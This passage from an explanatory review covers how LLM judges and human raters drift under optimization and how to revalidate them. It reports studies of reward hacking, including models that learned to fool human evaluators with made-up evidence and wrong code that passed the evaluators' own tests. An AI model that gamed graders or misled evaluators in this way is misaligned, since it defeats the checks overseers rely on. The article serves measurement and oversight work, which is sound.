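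The judge ranked responses about as well as a person did but was more lenient. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated the harm in the general advice setting at 2.5 on average, while the researchers rated it at 3.3. Its alpha in that setting was 0.640, compared with 0.796 for a researcher. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this leniency cancels out, because their main measure is the difference in harm between exploitable users and others. It cancels only if the judge is equally lenient toward responses to both groups, and just eight of the 150 responses were to users who weren't exploitable. If the judge mainly underrates the most harmful responses, it will also underestimate the difference.

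The policies had no direct incentive to exploit GPT-4.1-mini's errors, so its good agreement with humans shows only that a separate judge can remain usable on their outputs. The researchers did not check Llama's scores, which the policies did have an incentive to exploit, against human labels. They compared those scores with another language model's, and agreement was low.

The other check, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, covers 120 items, 15 for each of eight combinations of judge and task. Two annotators labeled every item using the judge's own instructions. GPT-5, the judge, matched them in 88% of comparisons, and they matched each other on 93% of items. 91% of GPT-5's positive verdicts matched the annotators' (precision 0.91), and it caught 86% of what they labeled positive (recall 0.86).

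In 90 of those items, the judge had to decide whether a system prompt or a model's written reasoning described a hacking strategy. Only 30 were responses to users. On those, GPT-5 matched the annotators in 80% of comparisons, while the annotators matched each other on 28 of 30. At most eight of the 30 responses came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the rest came from a model following an optimized prompt.

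One of the eight combinations comes close to testing the reward itself. In the flattery task, GPT-5-mini rewarded responses for agreeing with trusting users, and GPT-5 then used the same prompt to detect agreement. GPT-5 matched one annotator on 12 of 15 responses and the other on 10. It labeled six responses as agreeing, and each annotator labeled seven, so there is no sign that optimization made GPT-5 label responses as agreeing when people didn't.

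Samples this small can reveal a collapse in agreement but not a moderate decline. A match on 12 of 15 items is compatible with a true rate from 52% to 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 75%, a study would need about 100 labeled outputs from before optimization and 100 from after. Rare errors are even harder to detect, since a flaw absent from all 50 responses in one chatbot setting could still affect up to 6% of responses there. Neither study reports human agreement separately for outputs from before and after optimization, so neither can show a change in agreement.

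### When people accept the wrong answers

Human labels can become less accurate under optimization too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and another against a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, they had the model write a program and rewarded it if the program passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. They chose this rule because they had found in a pilot study that people usually check a program with a few simple tests.

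They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 computing students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Human approval of all three policies rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, although their correctness hardly improved. In the table, the error rate is the share of all human verdicts that were wrong. The false-accept rate here measures people's verdicts rather than an automated judge's, and it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

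| Task and reward | Human error rate, before | After | Human false-accept rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the initial model's.

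After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed all the evaluator's tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

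A judge can agree with people throughout such training if it makes the same mistakes they do. In the programming task, the two-test rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The usual validation, which measures agreement with humans, would therefore have favored the flawed rule over a perfect checker.

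Suppose 50 of 100 programs are correct, and people and the judge accept all of those. Of the 50 wrong programs, both accept 13 before training, both reject 33, and they disagree on four, with each side accepting two. Agreement is 96%, and each side accepts 15 wrong programs, a false-accept rate of 30%. After training, both accept 22 of the wrong programs, both reject 24, and they again disagree on four, with each side accepting two. Agreement is still 96%, but each side now accepts 24 wrong programs, a false-accept rate of 48%. Comparing the judge's verdicts with new human labels would not reveal that either had become less accurate.

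Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. The misleading outputs therefore seem to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. The study also did not test other time limits, so it can't show how much more time would have helped.

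The risk varies with how well people can check an output. The labelers in the summarization study could read the whole post and compare it with a summary of at most 48 tokens. The research-plan experts had 45 minutes, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could have preferred a plan that only looked sound. The judge in that study wasn't trained on human approval, as the reward models were, but unnecessary detail may still raise a plan's rating from both a language model and a hurried expert.

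### Judges inside the systems they grade

Shared evaluations that collect new human labels each year could show how LLM judges' agreement with humans changes as a field adopts them. One example is TREC, an annual series of evaluations for search systems, in which human assessors judge whether the documents that competing systems retrieve are relevant. Researchers have used these judgments to validate LLM judges such as UMBRELA, an LLM prompted to rate relevance.

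In the 2026 workshop paper *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that such validation becomes outdated as the field adopts the judges. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people on existing systems. Developers then build the same kind of judge into their systems to reorder search results, filter training data or guide the writing of an answer. The new systems therefore differ from those used for validation, and one can score well because it has access to the judge's preferences. In Dietz's extreme hypothetical, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search system.

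Evidence from TREC shows that judges inside systems can bring real improvements. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation involved systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Clarke and Dietz reported in 2025 that using UMBRELA to reorder results submitted to the track improved the rankings of several systems. They measured this with human relevance labels and a score that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language summary of the argument, also stresses that using a judge inside a system is not itself the problem.

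An automated judge can rank systems in the wrong order even when all of them have improved. Suppose two systems both start with a score of 50 from people and from the judge. One adds the judge as a component, which raises its human score to 55 and its judge score to 70. The other improves its search method, which raises both scores to 60. The judge now ranks the first system higher, although people score the second higher. Detecting this error requires human labels for both systems, to compare how much the judge overrates each. Testing only whether the added component raises the first system's human score would miss it.

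Machine translation has a similar problem, because some systems use an automatic metric to choose among candidate translations (best-of-n). The organizers of WMT, an annual translation competition, warned in 2025 that their preliminary ranking by automatic metrics could favor such systems. They base the official ranking on human evaluation.

Dietz also describes a limit that would apply even if systems and judges shared nothing. A judge can only distinguish systems by qualities it can recognize, so once the best systems all have those qualities, their scores will be nearly the same even if people can still see differences. To test this, developers could improve both good systems and the best ones with judge-based components, then check whether the judge separates the two groups as well as people do.

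Dietz thinks the usual safeguards may not last because developers can build them into their systems too. Developers can train a system against several judges as easily as against one, and varying the prompt doesn't change which kinds of output the underlying model tends to rate highly. This shows that developers could defeat a safeguard, but not that they have. Doing so takes effort and some knowledge of the evaluation, and a panel of judges that make different errors is still harder to satisfy by accident than a single judge. Keeping the judges secret helps less if, as stated in the summary, models from different companies were trained on much of the same text.

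Dietz therefore wants new human labels in every evaluation cycle, arguing that developers can't build human judgment into a system the way they can build in an automated judge. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because two simple tests imitated human verdicts closely enough for a policy to learn to fool people who had no part in its training. Labels collected after developers submit their systems can't have influenced those systems, but once the organizers publish the labels, developers can use them to train the next ones.

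## How to revalidate a judge

Revalidation means measuring a judge's agreement with humans again, on the outputs it now grades. Dietz wants new human labels in every evaluation cycle, but the outputs can change much faster than that within a single training run. A developer therefore has to decide which outputs people should label, how many, and when. Researchers have tested some of the six steps below, and the rest are proposals that follow from the evidence. No published study appears to have tested all six together.

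| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before optimization, measure the judge's false-accept rate for each known bad pattern, and how often the policy produces the pattern | Tested on mathematics problems |
| 2. Keep a set of human labels that nobody uses to tune the judge | Tested on ordinary outputs |
| 3. During optimization, have people grade current outputs blind, with extra labels for the highest scores | Proposal, though studies have used parts of it |
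| 4. Report false accepts and the human ceiling beside agreement | Established statistics |
| 5. Use the human labels to correct the judge's average score | Proved, and tested on ordinary outputs |
| 6. If agreement has fallen, change the judge or the rubric, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and repeat the checks | Partly tested |

### Before optimization

A pattern audit needs few human labels, because the developer writes the bad outputs and so already knows they are bad. For each pattern, such as a made-up citation or self-praise in an answer, the developer writes about a hundred examples and measures how often the judge accepts them. The developer then measures how often the policy produces the pattern on its own. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the product of these two rates, called the pattern's exposure, predicted which pattern a policy would exploit first.

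If a pattern doesn't appear in 10,000 outputs, its true rate is probably below 0.03%. At that starting rate, a run of 300 steps with 256 outputs each would contain about 23 undeserved passes, even if the judge accepted every instance. The policies in those experiments had received at least 234 by the time exploitation began, so the pattern is unlikely to matter in a 300-step run, though it could in one ten times as long.

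The audit can't cover patterns that nobody has thought of. It also needs repeating after each fix, because policies switched to another pattern when the researchers blocked the first. No one has tested whether exposure predicts anything for essays or medical advice.

The second precaution is to set aside human labels that are not used to write the judge's prompt or train the judge. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) show how well a judge can agree with humans outside its tuning sample. They had models turn structured facts, some deliberately false, into sentences, and had a judge rate each text's faithfulness to its input from 1 to 5. The researchers rated 540 outputs themselves, without seeing the judge's scores or the source models' names, and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's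 ratings closer to their own. They also rated 108 held-out outputs and gave the final prompt to three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning sample | Weighted kappa, held-out | Exact matches, tuning sample | Exact matches, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
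| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With this study's quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Every other judge matched the exact human rating more often on the held-out outputs, so those outputs weren't harder in general. Kochelka and colleagues read DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting, which makes sense because they had tuned the prompt to DeepSeek's mistakes. Nobody had tuned it to Kimi K3's mistakes, so the table doesn't show that Kimi K3 is immune to overfitting. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 108 outputs, chance alone could explain DeepSeek's 6.7-point drop in exact matches, so the evidence for overfitting is mostly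 the larger fall in kappa.

The choice of judge changed the study's main result. DeepSeek rated texts based on false facts 0.177 points lower than texts based on true ones, while Kimi K3 found a difference of only 0.049 points. Even Kimi K3 was not accurate enough to measure a difference this small. It rated texts 0.35 points higher than the humans did when the facts were true and 0.16 points higher when they were false, so its bias differed between the two groups by about four times the 0.049-point difference it found. Overall agreement would not have revealed this difference in bias. A judge under optimization has to compare outputs from before and after, so the gap between the judge's and the humans' average scores has to be calculated separately for each group.

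A held-out set also loses its value with repeated use. Suppose a developer tries 20 judge prompts, all of which truly agree with people on 70% of outputs, and keeps the one that does best on 108 held-out labels. If the prompts' errors are independent, the winner will appear to agree with people on about 78% of outputs, because picking the highest score favors lucky errors, as best-of-n does when a judge picks among outputs.

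### Grading current outputs

During optimization, human raters should grade a mixed batch of outputs from the current policy and from before training. If different people grade the two groups, or the same people grade them months apart, a change in the raters can look like a change in the judge. The raters shouldn't know which checkpoint or source model produced an output, or how the judge scored it. If the judge grades outputs from several source models, each model needs its own sample.

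High-scoring outputs should get extra human labels because selection and training favor them. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 60% of the top-scoring tenth of outputs and on 90% of the rest, so overall agreement is 87%. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 outputs from the top tenth, and the agreement estimate for that group would be uncertain by about 21 points either way. Labeling 100 outputs from the top tenth and 100 from the rest reduces this to about 10 points. The two groups must then be weighted by their real shares to get overall agreement (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90%), since the unweighted average would be 75%. This sampling makes the overall estimate slightly less certain, at 5.4 points either way instead of 4.7.

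Some uses of a judge require a different kind of label. If the judge picks one of several drafts, people should compare its pick with a random draft for the same prompt. If it applies a rubric, people should also say which answer they prefer overall, which can reveal that the rubric is incomplete. Where people can't easily spot mistakes, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the batch should include some outputs with known errors to measure how often people accept incorrect outputs. The benefit of these proposals under optimization is untested.

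#### The human ceiling

To measure the human ceiling, at least two people have to label the same outputs before discussing them. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models recognize and respond to physical risks, two experts independently scored 400 responses and then settled their disagreements. The paper reports how well the experts' first verdicts agreed with each other and how well the judges agreed with the settled verdicts. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because a settled verdict is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match.

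The same problem affects *IdeaScientist* (2026), where two experts' scores for 50 research proposals correlated at 0.56. The three best judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts, which the paper treats as about human level. But if any two experts correlate at 0.56, a third should correlate with the average of the first two at 0.56/√0.78, or about 0.63. By that standard, the judges came close to human level but did not reach it, although 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

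The ceiling can also differ greatly between the qualities a judge scores. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts grade 30 answers from an assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and staying within the assistant's intended scope. Pooling all four qualities gave 0.54, partly because differences between the qualities raise the pooled kappa.

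Granqvist and colleagues also showed each expert five of the questions twice. The experts repeated their own grade 82% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from experts grading inconsistently. One expert also marked only one answer as falling short of the intended scope while another marked 13, which the researchers attribute to different readings of the instructions. Clearer instructions would help more with that difference than a better judge would.

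#### False accepts

Revalidation should also report the judge's false-accept rate, the share of bad outputs it approves, alongside its agreement with humans. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the models on average approved 91% of the proposals that experts rated sound, but also 65% of those they rated unsound. Labels derived from ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave nearly the same false-accept rate on the same 327 proposals, so the high rate didn't depend on one group of raters.

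A more aggressive prompt cut the false-accept rate to about 15%. But macro-F1, which averages performance on the two kinds of proposal, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. This implies that the models had begun to reject many sound proposals. A developer who looked only at false accepts would have overestimated the improvement.

#### When to check again

A fixed schedule can miss a sudden change. Yang and colleagues found that hacking set in late in training, so a good result early in a run says little about the rest of it. The following events are reasonable triggers for a new check:

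- The training judge's score keeps rising while a stronger judge's score falls, or the policy's self-internalization gap has passed its peak.
- Outputs become much longer, or a phrase, format or type of refusal spreads.
- Someone changes the judge model, its prompt or the rubric, including through a provider's update.
- The judge starts to grade a new source model or a new kind of question.
- Training continues well past the last checked point, or the n in best-of-n increases.

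The first trigger has some experimental support, since a split between two graders' scores helped choose the checkpoint in the research-plan study. Nobody has measured how often the other triggers give false alarms.

### How many labels

Let p₁ be the agreement before optimization and p₂ the agreement after it. The number of labeled outputs needed in each group to detect the difference is roughly

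n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Drop in agreement | Labeled outputs per group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 75% | 100 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 |

About 90 new human labels are enough to detect a drop in agreement from 90% to 80% if thousands of labels exist from before optimization. With only 50 labels, an observed agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true figure could be as low as 70%, which would be a serious failure, or as high as 90%, which would mean no change.

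False accepts are harder to measure because only the bad outputs count toward the rate. If 40 of 200 labeled outputs are bad and the judge accepts 12 of them, the false-accept rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. On one part of *EmbodiSafety*, GPT-5 accepted 3 of 51 failed responses, a false-accept rate of 5.9% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 16%.

If the human ceiling (the rate at which people agree with each other) falls along with the judge's agreement, the outputs have become harder to grade and the judge may be no worse. With a ceiling of 90%, a study needs about 340 outputs per group, each labeled by two people, to detect that the judge has fallen 10 points further below it. This assumes that the judge's disagreements with a person are independent of disagreements between people.

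These numbers assume one output per prompt. If four outputs are labeled for each of 50 prompts, and the judge's errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 labels are only as informative as about 105 independent ones. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

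Revalidating a judge on expert work takes a lot of human time. GDPval's experts needed more than an hour per comparison, so two groups of 200 comparisons, with two graders each, would take over 800 hours. It takes less expert time to have a reference panel grade every checkpoint and people grade only the one the developer intends to use. But the panel may share the training judge's errors, in which case it would miss a problem in the checkpoints that people don't grade.

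### Correcting the judge's average score

Human labels can also make the judge's average score usable again. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over a large set of outputs and adds a correction from a small set that people have labeled too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write the estimate as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

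The first sum adds the judge's verdicts s̃ on the N outputs without human labels. The second adds the differences between the human verdict s and the judge's verdict s̃ on the n outputs that have both verdicts.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 200 chosen at random. The judge and the humans both accept 126 of the 200 and both reject 34. The judge alone accepts 36, and the humans alone accept 4. The judge therefore passes 81% of the 200, and the humans pass 65%. Subtracting this 16-point difference from the original 80% gives an estimate of 64%, with a margin of error of ±5.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 65%, with a margin of ±6.6 points.

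A weighted mix of these two estimates does slightly better. In this example, the best weight on the corrected score is 0.66, which reduces the margin to 5.5 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 286 of them, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts help as much as about 86 additional human labels.

The labels must come from the outputs under study. The estimate is then unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and unlike the correction by Lee and colleagues, it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs have stayed the same. Labels from before training don't give this protection. If high-scoring outputs are overrepresented among the labels, evaluators have to calculate the correction within each score group and then weight the results. The method corrects only the average, so it doesn't identify which outputs are bad, and a policy that trains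 on the judge's raw scores will keep exploiting the judge's errors.

#### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can replace at most a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' verdicts on the model's outputs. This limit holds no matter how many outputs the judge grades. In the example, ρ² is 0.31, so the judge can replace at most 31% of the human labels.

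They then show that if the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half the labels. In a yes-or-no classification task, this condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, as is usually the case when an older model evaluates a new and better one.

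The actual saving is often smaller. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct and the judge is right about 90% of all the answers. If the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, ρ² is only 0.20. If its only errors are rejecting correct answers, ρ² is 0.44. The saving can be zero at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of labels, and unbiased estimates that use only the scores and not the content of the prompts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. The theorem assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't account for outputs that mislead people.

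The limit doesn't apply when grading is easier than doing the task, for example because the judge has a verified answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the number of labels needed could fall to as little as a quarter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the largest possible reduction in labels with pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2 7B. On MT-Bench, it stayed below two for all six models. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling rarely raised the reduction above a factor of two.

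### Changing the judge

If a check shows that agreement has collapsed, developers can keep the same judge and go back to an earlier checkpoint or a smaller n. Alternatively, they can retrain the judge, revise its rubric or replace the model behind it.

Retraining judges on newer models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in all nine of Singh and colleagues' main comparisons, though in some cases only slightly. Their labels came from known answers, but for open-ended work people have to supply the labels, and the developer needs a further set of labels to test the retrained judge. Many developers can't retrain a commercial model and can only revise its prompt, which carries the risk that DeepSeek's held-out result illustrates.

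#### Updating the rubric during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses rubrics with too few criteria for what an answer should avoid. In its example, a chemistry rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky in a test for carbon dioxide, and an answer that adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about acidic conditions gets the same score. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of responses during training and derives new criteria from their differences, including criteria for potential errors.

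Other methods update the grading criteria at different points in training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu, a 2025 system for research reports, adds negative rules when reward hacking appears in training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy and updates both within each training step, so the criteria become more detailed as the policy improves.

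These methods can fill gaps in a rubric, but they react to behavior the policy has already shown. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes this criticism and instead simulates hacking before training, then repairs the rubric to catch the defects it finds. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that updated rubrics generally leave the scoring procedure unchanged. If the judge gives credit for claims that an answer only implies, it can make the same mistake on every new criterion. Conversely, Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge doesn't prevent hacking when the rubric omits important faults. A developer therefore has to find out whether the rubric or the judge has failed before choosing a remedy.

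Updating the rubric also makes earlier and later scores incomparable. Suppose an answer earns 9 of 10 points, and the developer then adds a five-point criterion for avoiding unsupported claims, which the answer fails. Its score falls from 0.9 to 9/15, or 0.6, although the answer hasn't changed. To track progress, the developer needs a separate, fixed measure. *MetaRubric* (2026), which also adapts rubrics to the policy's responses, uses three stronger judges on a separate test set for this purpose. That is better than relying on the training reward, but it doesn't measure agreement with humans.

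#### Switching to a newer model

A newer judge that is better at most tasks doesn't necessarily agree more with experts on a particular one, though a stronger judge did reduce reward hacking in the medical and science experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether better models agree more with experts about AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and groups of four experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed and came from researchers who said they were confident.

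The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, but a developer can't assume a newer judge has closed it. The developer can test this before switching by comparing the old and new judges against the same held-out labels.

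The human ceiling in this test also depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Discussing the pairs and keeping only confident ratings raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. On the unfiltered ratings, a judge near chance would have nearly matched the human agreement rate. The setup may also have lowered the models' scores. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

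### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't repeat any of these checks unless developers say how they used a judge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Three of its 28 criteria concern automated graders. Developers should disclose:

- which model did the grading, and whether they fine-tuned or otherwise modified it
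- the grading instructions or rubric, with an example prompt, and how they combined scores if they ran the grader several times
- whether they compared the grader with human experts, with another automated grader, or with nothing, and for human experts, how many there were and their qualifications

For full credit on the last item, developers should also report an agreement statistic, such as kappa, and whether it covers all the outputs or a subset. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, three microbiologists grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlate with the automated grader's at about 0.8. When people do the grading, developers should describe the graders and report whether they graded blind, how they settled disagreements, and how well they agreed with one another.

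STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer who never validated the grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports that predate it, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise advises evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. These records would at least show that a judge had changed between two evaluations.

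The three grader criteria leave out some facts that matter once developers optimize against judges. A developer can satisfy them with a correlation measured on an older model's answers, without giving a false-accept rate or saying whether training used the same grader or a related one. In a few more lines, developers could state which model and checkpoint each agreement figure comes from, and which judges supplied rewards or selected outputs. Readers could then tell whether the figure describes the outputs the judge now grades.
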